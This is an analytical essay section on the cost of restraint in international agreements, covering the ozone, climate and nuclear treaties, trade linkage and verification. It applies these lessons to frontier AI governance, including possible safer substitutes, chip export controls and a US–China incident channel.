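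During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

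Talks and an incident channel could help two governments in an assurance game by giving each a better idea of what the other is doing. But agreeing to them requires little sacrifice and doesn't limit what either country can build. Even two governments in deadlock would have reason to want a way to stop an accident from turning into a war.

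## The cost of restraint and the availability of substitutes

A country that gives up a chemical, a fuel or a weapon loses only what the best substitute cannot provide. American analysts expected this loss to be small for CFCs and large for greenhouse gases. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* sets out their projections of each treaty's effects on the United States.

| | Benefits ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Benefit per dollar of cost |
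|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 0 | 325 | $0 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.

### Which games the figures imply

Subtracting the costs of the Montreal Protocol from its benefits gives the United States a payoff of 3,554 if everyone acted (R), 1,352 if it acted alone (S) and 0 if nobody acted (P). Cutting CFCs alone was therefore far better for the United States than joining others in doing nothing. The figures leave out T, the payoff from doing nothing while others cut, but T could exceed R only if other countries' cuts alone gave the United States more than 99 percent of the treaty's benefits. Otherwise, the United States was in a harmony game, in which cutting was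 its better choice whatever other countries did.

Kyoto gives the opposite result. The United States would lose 313 if every country complied and 325 if it complied alone. It would lose nothing if no country complied, and it might gain up to 12 if every country but itself complied. This payoff ordering (T > P > R > S) is called deadlock.

The deadlock was over Kyoto's terms, however, not over every possible climate treaty. Sunstein cites a projection that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, partly because developing countries had no emissions limits. Fully global emissions trading would have lowered the American cost from $325 billion to $91 billion, still more than seven times the benefit.

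### How far to trust the figures

The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) for its rules on CFCs. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. The agency valued each death avoided at $3 million and discounted future costs and benefits by 2 percent a year. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the value of the deaths avoided falls from $3,440 billion to $54 billion, because many of those deaths would occur far in the future. The costs fall less sharply, from $21 billion to $5 billion, but the benefits still far exceed them.

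The discount rate matters more for free riding. The EPA also estimated that if fewer foreign countries joined, the value of the deaths avoided in the United States would fall by $75 billion. Suppose an American refusal to take part would have reduced it by the same amount. At a 2 percent discount rate, the United States would still do better by spending $21 billion on cuts than by leaving them to others. At 6 percent, if that $75 billion shrinks in the same proportion as the other benefits, it is worth little more than $1 billion, less than the $5 billion cost. The country would then want to act if nobody else did and to free ride if everyone else acted, which is the ordering in chicken. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the case for harmony depends on how much a government cares about people not yet born.

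Officials knew this at the time, according to DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003). Once they decided to treat generations equally, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation. CEI, an American group that campaigns for deregulation, says in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that the EPA of the early 1990s grossly overstated the risks of ozone loss. But at a 2 percent discount rate, the 1988 analysis would have to overstate the treaty's benefits 170-fold before they fell below its cost.

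It is unclear whether these numbers influenced anyone, since the final analysis appeared almost a year after the United States signed the treaty. Earlier evidence comes from a folder of White House papers, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would bring benefits about 100 times its costs, and they insisted that the cabinet see this estimate. But it helped to defend a policy that other officials had already chosen, since the American negotiating position dated from the previous November and already included long-term cuts of as much as 95 percent.

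The same papers cast doubt on harmony. Officials wrote that American action alone would not be effective in protecting the ozone layer, and they wanted to spare American industry the disadvantage of regulating first. But they could not count on avoiding regulation, because a court had ordered the EPA to propose a decision on further domestic rules by December 1987 and the law set a low threshold for requiring them. The administration therefore had to compare a treaty (R) with the risk of regulating alone (S), and the treaty was better on any estimate.

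Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, denies that cost-benefit analysis was decisive. He credits both a coalition of scientists and officials, who prevailed despite White House resistance, and American manufacturers, who wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. The dates support his account of where the policy came from, but they do not show that it would have survived the cabinet if the economists had found that its costs exceeded its benefits.

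The Kyoto figures have a similar problem, because Sunstein took them from a book published in 2000, three years after the Senate's 95–0 vote. Daniel Magraw, a government official for most of the 1990s, recalls no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis that had much influence on American policy. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Magraw (2008) blames a Congress opposed to regulation and an administration with ties to the oil industry, among other things. He also objects to judging Kyoto on its own, because developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut first. If Kyoto had led to a broader treaty, its benefits would have included part of what that treaty achieved.

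Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, raise a different objection, that the projections treat a small chance of an enormous loss as a modest but certain loss. They suggest treating emissions cuts as insurance, for which people willingly pay more than their average loss. One of the studies behind the figures estimated that a climate catastrophe would cost the United States and China each 22.1 percent of national income. A treaty that lowered the chance of one by a percentage point would be worth 0.22 percent of income on average, and more to a government that wanted to avoid the risk. The insurance argument strengthens the case for deep cuts more than the case for Kyoto, which would barely have changed the temperature.

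### How companies replaced CFCs

A substitute lowers c, the cost of acting in the ten-country model. Suppose a chemical is worth 12 to each country that uses it, and each country that gives it up brings every country a benefit of 1. With no substitute, c is 12 and the countries are in deadlock. With a substitute worth 8, c falls to 4 and they face a prisoner's dilemma. With a substitute worth 11.5, c is 0.5 and each country switches without a treaty.

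Aerosol makers had good substitutes early. By 1985, after the United States had banned most CFC sprays, aerosols there used only about 8,000 tonnes of the controlled chemicals a year. Refrigeration used about 79,000 tonnes and foam-making about 70,000. Replacing CFCs in those last two uses required new chemicals, and the CFC makers were the companies best able to develop them.

The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. According to Greenpeace, a campaigning group and one of DuPont's fiercest critics, the company promised in 1975 to stop making the chemicals if they proved harmful. Greenpeace also says DuPont suspended its research on alternatives after Reagan took office and the threat of new regulation receded. American producers changed their position in 1986, when their industry alliance accepted the need for international limits. Sunstein links the change to progress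 on substitutes.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) emphasises profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement offered DuPont and a few other producers new markets that might pay better and that none of them could easily have created alone. The White House papers cite DuPont's estimate that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so customers would have kept buying from whichever company still sold CFCs. Regulation solved this by stopping every producer from selling the cheaper product.

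Customers could bear the higher price of CFC substitutes because CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute five times as expensive would add $8, or about 1.3 percent.

The substitutes were not ready when governments signed the treaty. In May 1987 officials expected them to take five to ten years, and probably closer to ten. Companies had to choose a production process, run toxicity tests lasting three to four years and build factories, while their customers redesigned equipment. EPA officials and others argued that a freeze on CFCs would not bring the new chemicals to market quickly, because users had cheaper ways to use less of them. They thought only a cut of at least 50 percent would raise the price of CFCs enough to make users switch.

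Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested whether the Montreal Protocol itself encouraged research. She compared work on molecules that could replace CFCs with work on molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, science and innovation on the CFC substitutes grew substantially more. General progress in chemistry should have helped both groups, so the comparison is good evidence that ozone policy made a difference. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the treaty itself, because alarm over the ozone hole and the prospect of national rules also affected only the first group.

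Dugoua disputes the common account that governments agreed because substitutes were readily available and the problem was cheap to solve. But her results are consistent with the idea that early progress on substitutes helped produce the Montreal Protocol. The threat of regulation encouraged some research, and its promising results softened the industry's opposition. The treaty then made it profitable to finish developing the substitutes, which helped lower the cost of restraint.

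Some ozone-depleting chemicals were hard to replace. Halons, used in certain fire extinguishers, accounted for about a fifth of the ozone-depleting potential of the chemicals the United States used in 1985. In 1987 officials were willing to freeze halons but not to cut them, because the military needed them. Asthma inhalers also depended on CFCs, and treaty members granted "essential use exemptions" for them, which DeCanio and Catherine Norman later analysed. Such exemptions let governments agree to eliminate most uses without waiting for replacements for the last few.

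The 1988 analysis also listed unknown environmental hazards from new replacement chemicals among the costs it could not measure. One of those hazards turned out to be the warming that HFCs cause.

### What nuclear limits left available

The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing, and the superpowers used this substitute heavily. By the Arms Control Association's count, 815 of the 1,030 American tests and 496 of the 715 Soviet tests were underground, and most of these underground tests took place after 1963. The two countries therefore gave up little of military value by signing.

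Underground testing was a substitute that reduced fallout but did little to end the arms race. The 1972 launcher freeze left multiple warheads unrestricted, and these were a worse substitute because they increased the danger. A useful substitute has to provide the benefit of an activity without its harm, and negotiators can reach an easy agreement by leaving open an option that doesn't.

Ending underground tests required another substitute. In the 1990s the American government invested in computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its warheads without exploding them. The United States signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents worried about Russian or Chinese cheating, but another of their main arguments was that the new methods might not keep the arsenal reliable. A country that doubts the substitute will expect to lose more by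 restraint, even if it trusts every other signatory.

### Cheaper clean energy

When governments negotiated Kyoto, wind and solar power were expensive alternatives to coal and gas. Their average costs fell between 2010 and 2024, according to estimates by the International Renewable Energy Agency.

| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from large solar plants, per kilowatt-hour | $0.417 | $0.043 | 90 percent |
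| Electricity from onshore wind, per kilowatt-hour | $0.113 | $0.034 | 70 percent |
| Battery storage projects, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 | 93 percent |

The agency found that 91 percent of the renewable capacity added in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have. Where this is the case, a country that needs a new power station gains by choosing a renewable one whatever other countries do. This part of the problem has moved from a prisoner's dilemma towards a harmony game.

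Cheap solar power leaves much of the climate problem unsolved. An existing coal plant only has to cover its fuel and running costs to stay in business, so new solar power must be much cheaper to displace it than to beat a new coal plant. Grids also need backup for long periods without wind or sun, and steel, cement, aviation and farming have fewer cheap low-carbon alternatives. Barrett points out that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide at any level eventually requires zero net emissions, so countries cannot stop after making the cheap cuts.

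Cheaper technology also affects major emitters differently. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so it can profit when other countries stop burning coal. Sunstein expected China to cut its emissions sharply out of self-interest only if climate change threatened it as seriously as ozone loss had threatened the United States. A profitable substitute gives China a reason to cut even if its estimate of the damage stays the same. India has growing reasons to switch because it imports much of its oil and faces severe damage from warming, though it also has a great deal of coal.

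Deadlock remains plausible for Russia, which depends on oil and gas exports. The projections Sunstein used also showed Russia gaining slightly from 2.5 °C of warming. Those projections are old and speculative, but cheap solar power still does not replace the income a fossil-fuel exporter would lose. The United States is a major producer of oil and gas and a large market for clean energy, which helps explain why its preferences vary so much with the party in power.

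Sunstein also discussed California, which accepted the cost of cutting emissions partly in the hope of lowering that cost. A 2006 law required the state to return to its 1990 emissions by 2020, about 25 percent below the projected level. The law could have almost no direct effect on the climate, but it might lead to cheaper technology that others would copy. California met the target four years early, but cheap equipment from abroad helped, so this success does not prove that the law created the substitutes.

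### What could replace frontier AI

The substitute for a CFC was another chemical that could cool the same refrigerator. Researchers and policymakers have considered several possible substitutes for frontier AI (the most capable general systems of their time), but finding one is harder because people disagree about which of its properties are dangerous and which uses matter most.

| Possible substitute | What it would keep | What it might lose |
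|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, built for one kind of task | Much of the value in fields such as drug discovery | Work that crosses many fields or changes unexpectedly |
| Slower, more heavily tested development | Most benefits, but later | The lead over a rival that does not slow down |
| Capable systems that do not act on their own | Predictions, explanations and advice | The labour saved by handing over whole jobs |

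The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for restraint in *Keep the Future Human*. He says the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that tools that lack at least one of these could provide most of what people want from AI. For example, a hospital that wants a better drug does not need a system that can also run a company. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up science or to check the plans of more autonomous systems.

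On the other side, the writer Gwern Branwen argued early on, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that a system that can act gets more done than one that waits for a person to carry out its advice. It can also choose what to learn and which experiments to run. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to turn tools into agents. If he is right, autonomy is a large part of what customers pay for.

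CFCs presented a similar difficulty, because the stability that made them useful also made them a danger to ozone. Chemists added hydrogen to the molecule, which made the replacements stable enough for use in a refrigerator but caused most of what escaped to break down lower in the atmosphere. They knew which property to change and could measure whether they had changed it. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how much autonomy a system can have before it becomes dangerous, and a user can turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its answers.

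Slower development avoids this problem because it gives up no capability permanently. The loss from delay depends on how much people value having the benefits sooner. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a one-year delay lowers the value of a stream of benefits by about 5 percent, and a five-year delay lowers it by 22 percent. For a company whose investors expect 15 percent a year, the same delays lower it by 13 and 50 percent. Patients who die waiting for a treatment lose far more than these figures suggest. But a delay that prevents a catastrophe protects the whole stream of benefits.

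These calculations assume that everyone slows down. In RAND's model, a country that slows alone loses part of its chance at the first-mover advantage, and no safer substitute can replace being first. A safer substitute could therefore satisfy hospitals and software buyers without changing a defence ministry's preferences.

Commercial pressure has also grown quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

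These figures do not measure the cost of restraint. Anthropic earned its revenue from existing models, and a limit on more powerful ones need not stop those sales. Data centres could run existing or narrow systems, so not all the spending on them would be wasted. But the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing, and a company that could not release better models would lose its advantage as competitors caught up. Investors, suppliers and lenders would share the loss, which gives many of them a reason to oppose a limit.

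DuPont's CFC business was becoming less profitable, the company had promising replacements, and regulation would force customers to buy them. An AI company might be in a similar position if governments required extensive testing or a safer design and it could provide these better than its competitors. It would then have reason to support such rules, especially if they also applied to foreign companies. For now, though, an AI company's most profitable product is the one a treaty would restrict, and no company has shown that customers will pay as much for a safer replacement.

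## Trade restrictions and payments as reasons to join

A country that expects to lose from restraint may still join a treaty if other members pay it, or if staying out would be worse for it than joining. The Montreal Protocol used both a fund and a trade ban. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites Wagner's study of ratification dates as evidence that the ban led countries to follow one another into the treaty. The paper also describes a treaty on oil pollution at sea that worked similarly, by setting a new technical standard for tankers and allowing coastal states to keep ships that did not meet it out of their ports.

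Unleaded petrol spread without a treaty. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), Heal and Kunreuther explain that the United States moved first and paid to find a new additive and adapt engines. Japanese and European carmakers already had to build these engines for their American customers, so other countries only had to convert their refineries. Large markets could put pressure on other countries over refrigerators, tankers and cars because all three cross borders, but much of what causes climate change, such as heating a house or running a power station, does not.

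### The Kigali Amendment

Kyoto limited HFCs, the climate-warming replacements for CFCs, together with carbon dioxide and other gases. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal could have controlled such industrial gases more effectively. Governments adopted such an agreement for HFCs in Kigali in 2016, when HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year.

The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) sets each country's limits relative to a baseline.

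| | Baseline years | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 10 percent cut from 2019 | 40 percent from 2024, 70 from 2029, 80 from 2034 | 85 percent from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze from 2024 | 10 percent from 2029, 30 from 2035, 50 from 2040 | 80 percent from 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | Freeze from 2028 | 10 percent from 2032, 20 from 2037, 30 from 2042 | 85 percent from 2047 |

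Members will also stop trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment, but only from 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Pakistan joined in 2025 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Looking back on 2025*), eight years before the ban starts. Some governments may have joined early because they expected the ban, but none had yet lost any trade to it. The 22 countries still outside include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. If many of them ratify shortly before 2033, that will be better evidence that the ban matters.

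Payments started much sooner. The Multilateral Fund gave 141 developing countries a total of $18.7 million to help them ratify the amendment and prepare to comply, according to a July 2026 draft of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The final version, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), lists 91 national plans with $174.5 million in funding, or about $1.9 million each. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reports. In November, governments agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimate.

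World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries they peaked in 2022, before any limit applied. The Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement, but 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of these countries, and higher use in the baseline years raised their later limits. The formula is also generous because it adds 65 percent of a country's baseline for HCFCs, the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing, to its average HFC use. A country that averaged 100 units of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 100 may use 165. Legal Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China's HFC production has been 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its treaty limits in total, but some of that gap probably comes from the formula.

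*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares 40 rich members with a weighted average of countries that had weaker limits or none. It estimates that Kigali lowered the members' yearly HFC emissions by about 12 percent of their 1990 level, and finds no such effect for Kyoto or Paris. It attributes the reduction to Kigali's trade restrictions and payments, but these explain it poorly, because the data end in 2022, eleven years before the trade ban starts, and rich countries pay into the Fund instead of receiving money from it. The European Union had also begun cutting HFCs under its own law before Kigali. Many of the comparison countries were in their baseline years, when they had a reason to use more HFCs, so the estimate may be too high.

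### A club with a tariff

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) makes the best-known proposal for applying trade penalties to carbon dioxide. Members would adopt a common carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He prefers this to a duty based on each product's carbon content, which would be complicated and put little pressure on non-members. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal plants.

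Nordhaus calculates that with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a 2 percent tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year as the only country outside the club. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to others. The threat to impose the tariff is credible in his model because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so members gain from imposing it. That gain could disappear if outsiders responded with their own tariffs, so Nordhaus wants countries to change trade law to forbid retaliation.

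According to Peterson's *Climate Club*, Nordhaus found high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne with a 4 percent tariff. The club fails at higher prices because the cost of membership rises faster than the penalty for staying out. Suppose meeting a carbon price of $25 costs a country 4 units a year, and each further cut in emissions costs steadily more. Meeting a price of $50 then costs about 16 units, and $100 costs about 64. If the tariff would cost the country 20 units a year as an outsider, it would join at $50 but not at $100. Members can raise the tariff, but a higher tariff also shrinks the trade it applies to.

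*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate and members choose the penalties that benefit them most. If the European Union and the United States start the club, the highest carbon price at which every country joins is $53 a tonne, which cuts global emissions by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, that price rises to $89 and the cut to 28 percent. This is about two-thirds of the cut an ideal global carbon price would achieve, compared with one-third for a club founded by the European Union alone. Bourany (2024) also finds that a wider club requires a lower carbon tax.

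These results assume that the founders stay committed. The United States has reversed its position on the Paris Agreement more than once, so a club that relied on it as a founder could lose much of its power after one election.

### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg point out that Nordhaus uses a computer algorithm to select the outcome, which hides the risk that countries fail to coordinate. In their own model, linking trade to a public good produces either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game once outsiders can retaliate. In the coordination game, a country gains by joining only if more than half of the others have joined.

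They tested the coordination game on 600 students in groups of five. Each student repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a public good. In the unlinked game, all players also received the benefits of free trade, whether or not they contributed. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost the benefits of trading with each other. The instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods.

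In the version with high gains from trade, each player earned 22 per round if all contributed and 17 if nobody did. Linking cut a lone free rider's payoff from 25 to 13, but it also cut a lone contributor's from 14 to 2. With low gains from trade, linking cut a lone free rider's payoff from 17 to 13, just below the 14 that each player earned if all five contributed.

Groups played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on whether to link, with five rounds after each vote. In some groups, one member's vote was enough to link. In others, linking needed three of the five votes when trade gains were high and four when trade gains were low, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

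| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 80 percent | 80 percent | 94 percent |
| High | 3, with commitment | 50 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| Low | 1 | 100 percent | 75 percent | 72 percent |
| Low | 4, with commitment | 40 percent | 75 percent | 100 percent |

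When one player could impose linkage, groups tried it sooner but often failed to coordinate, especially when the gains from trade were low. After a failure, they either kept failing or went back to the unlinked game in 15 of 18 cases. A majority vote without the commitment did no better than letting one player decide. The commitment therefore seems to be what helped groups coordinate, much as Montreal's ratification threshold protected the countries that joined first.

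Barrett and Dannenberg chose payoffs under which linkage could work. They leave open whether countries' gains from trade are large enough, relative to their gains from free riding on climate, to make the real game a coordination game.

### Legitimacy and the European border charge

A penalty has to be severe to make a country accept deep cuts, but Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible. He also asks who has the right to decide what a particular country owes. Outsiders who consider the terms unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. When Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry because they wanted it kept in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

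The European Union chose the kind of carbon duty that Nordhaus rejected. Since January 2026, importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge based on the emissions from producing these goods. They do not start buying the certificates to pay it until February 2027, so the first year's trade figures provide little evidence of its full effect.

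In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the best possible border taxes lower global emissions by only 1.3 percent. A tax based on a national industry average gives an individual foreign factory no reason to become cleaner, and it doesn't cover anything that isn't traded internationally. Lower demand for fuel in the taxing countries also makes fuel cheaper elsewhere.

The European charge may do more by influencing foreign governments, because it deducts any carbon price that a producer has already paid at home. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European price is €75 a tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer owes €150. If the exporting country introduces a carbon price of €30, its treasury collects €60 and the importer owes €90. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year.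 Both governments had other reasons, and neither change amounts to joining a treaty. Russia challenged the European charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, a milder response than the trade war Barrett feared.

### Reactors for states without bombs

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were to get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* describes civilian nuclear assistance as a benefit that members can withhold from one country without harming the rest.

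Suppliers did not always withhold nuclear technology from countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules. In 1992 they made inspection of all of a country's nuclear facilities a condition of major sales. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from that condition, so it could buy foreign reactors while keeping its weapons. A supplier that wants a sale or an ally can be tempted to reward a country that stays out.

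North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it reactors, and withdrew in 2003. The offer may have persuaded it to sign, but did not lead to lasting restraint. Most other members never tried to build a bomb, and many had alliances or other reasons not to want one, so the treaty's high membership is little evidence of how much the reward mattered.

The reward also carries a danger, because plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it for weapons too. Montreal's reward did not have this problem, since the Multilateral Fund helped countries stop using CFCs.

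### Advanced chips as leverage

Training the most capable AI models requires large numbers of advanced chips, and a few companies control most of the steps in making them.

| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
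| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of leading AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slower chips that just complied with them, and extended them to high-speed memory in December 2024. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

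The United States has since sold some of the access it withheld. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. Washington was therefore willing to trade access, but it asked for money rather than limits on AI development.

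China's dependence on foreign chips is also shrinking. At the end of 2025, its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making AI chips for Huawei with older machines, though in much smaller numbers than TSMC and with a shortage of high-speed memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. Chinese output has probably grown in 2026. Beijing discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025, which suggests that it would accept slower hardware to become less dependent.

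Access to chips could nevertheless draw countries into an AI treaty. Suppliers can deny chips to one country while selling them to others, and sales records could help show who is complying. The main objection is that the United States adopted its chip export controls to stay ahead of China, and it cannot offer China equal access without giving up that advantage.

RAND's model of the race to AGI gives a way to weigh this objection. In the model, being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a race lowers each country's payoff by c. Suppose that the controls give the United States a 75 percent chance of winning a race, and that a treaty would give China equal access to chips in return for restraint.

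| Harm from racing (c) | United States, racing with controls | China, racing under controls | Each country under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

China prefers the treaty in both cases, but the United States prefers it only if c is above 2. Partial access would be easier to agree on. If the treaty left the United States with a 60 percent chance of being first, the expected payoff would be 6.8 for the United States and 5.2 for China, and the United States would accept once c exceeded 1.2. So controls meant to preserve a lead can also be used to reward membership, but only if the leading government fears the race enough to give up part of its lead.

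Even then, each government would have to trust the other to keep its side of the exchange. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so a country could stock up and then leave the treaty, much as a state can misuse a civilian nuclear plant. China would have reason to doubt that supplies would continue, since American rules on the H20 chip changed twice within months. China can also retaliate with export controls of its own. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce.

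The offer would be more persuasive to countries that want data centres but cannot make advanced chips. Their position resembles South Korea's when it faced the CFC trade ban. The Biden administration came close to such an offer in January 2025, when it issued a rule that capped chip sales to most countries but let companies that met security requirements buy more. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

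## Verifying warheads, chemicals, emissions and AI training

A country could accept the money, market access or chips that come with a treaty and then secretly break its promise. The other members have to notice in time to respond. Monitoring means gathering information on what a country does, and verification means using that information to judge whether it complies.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse to give inspectors enough access to catch cheating because the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country attack or outarm the one they are inspecting. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals rarely limit their weapons, but the paper finds it incomplete because a government can prove its compliance by granting enough access.

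### How good monitoring has to be

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. They can instead make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second gives it better terms in their disputes. If the second state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
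|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next round's payoffs | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one round | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| S | What the deal saves both sides together, compared with having no deal | 1 |
| k | Cost of one round of arming | 0.2 |
| W | The arming state's payoff once it has the new weapons | 7, 8 or 9 |
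| V | Its payoff if the deal collapses before it has them | 4 |

The right side of the formula is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the punishment a cheater can expect. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The other side withdraws this reward if it detects the cheater's effort before it succeeds, or once the effort succeeds and reveals the new weapons.

| Payoff from arming (W) | Temptation | Lowest τ that supports a deal |
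|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 9 percent |
| 9 | 0.25 | 20 percent |

Each extra unit of W adds δλ, or 0.09, to the temptation, and with the other values fixed, only a higher τ can offset this. A few hidden bombs matter much more when the other side has none, which is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban.

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, inspections can raise τ. But they may also raise the monitoring state's payoff from conflict, which is 5 in this example. With W at 9, the deal fails if inspections raise that payoff above about 5.7, because the states' best payoffs from breaking the deal would then total more than the deal is worth.

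If inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a deal is always possible in the model, however large W is. With perfect monitoring, the other side can respond to cheating as soon as it starts, so the cheater does no better than it would without a deal. This result assumes that little arming can happen in one round. If λ were 1, τ would drop out of the formula, and better monitoring could not help.

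### Iraq and the years between the wars

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors. It had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the regime's fear for its security. The office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials express this fear about the inspectors' requests.

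American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. The recordings are good evidence that the danger mattered. But Iraq also planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to resist permanent inspections. An American government that wanted Saddam gone might also have invaded even if Iraq had accepted full inspections.

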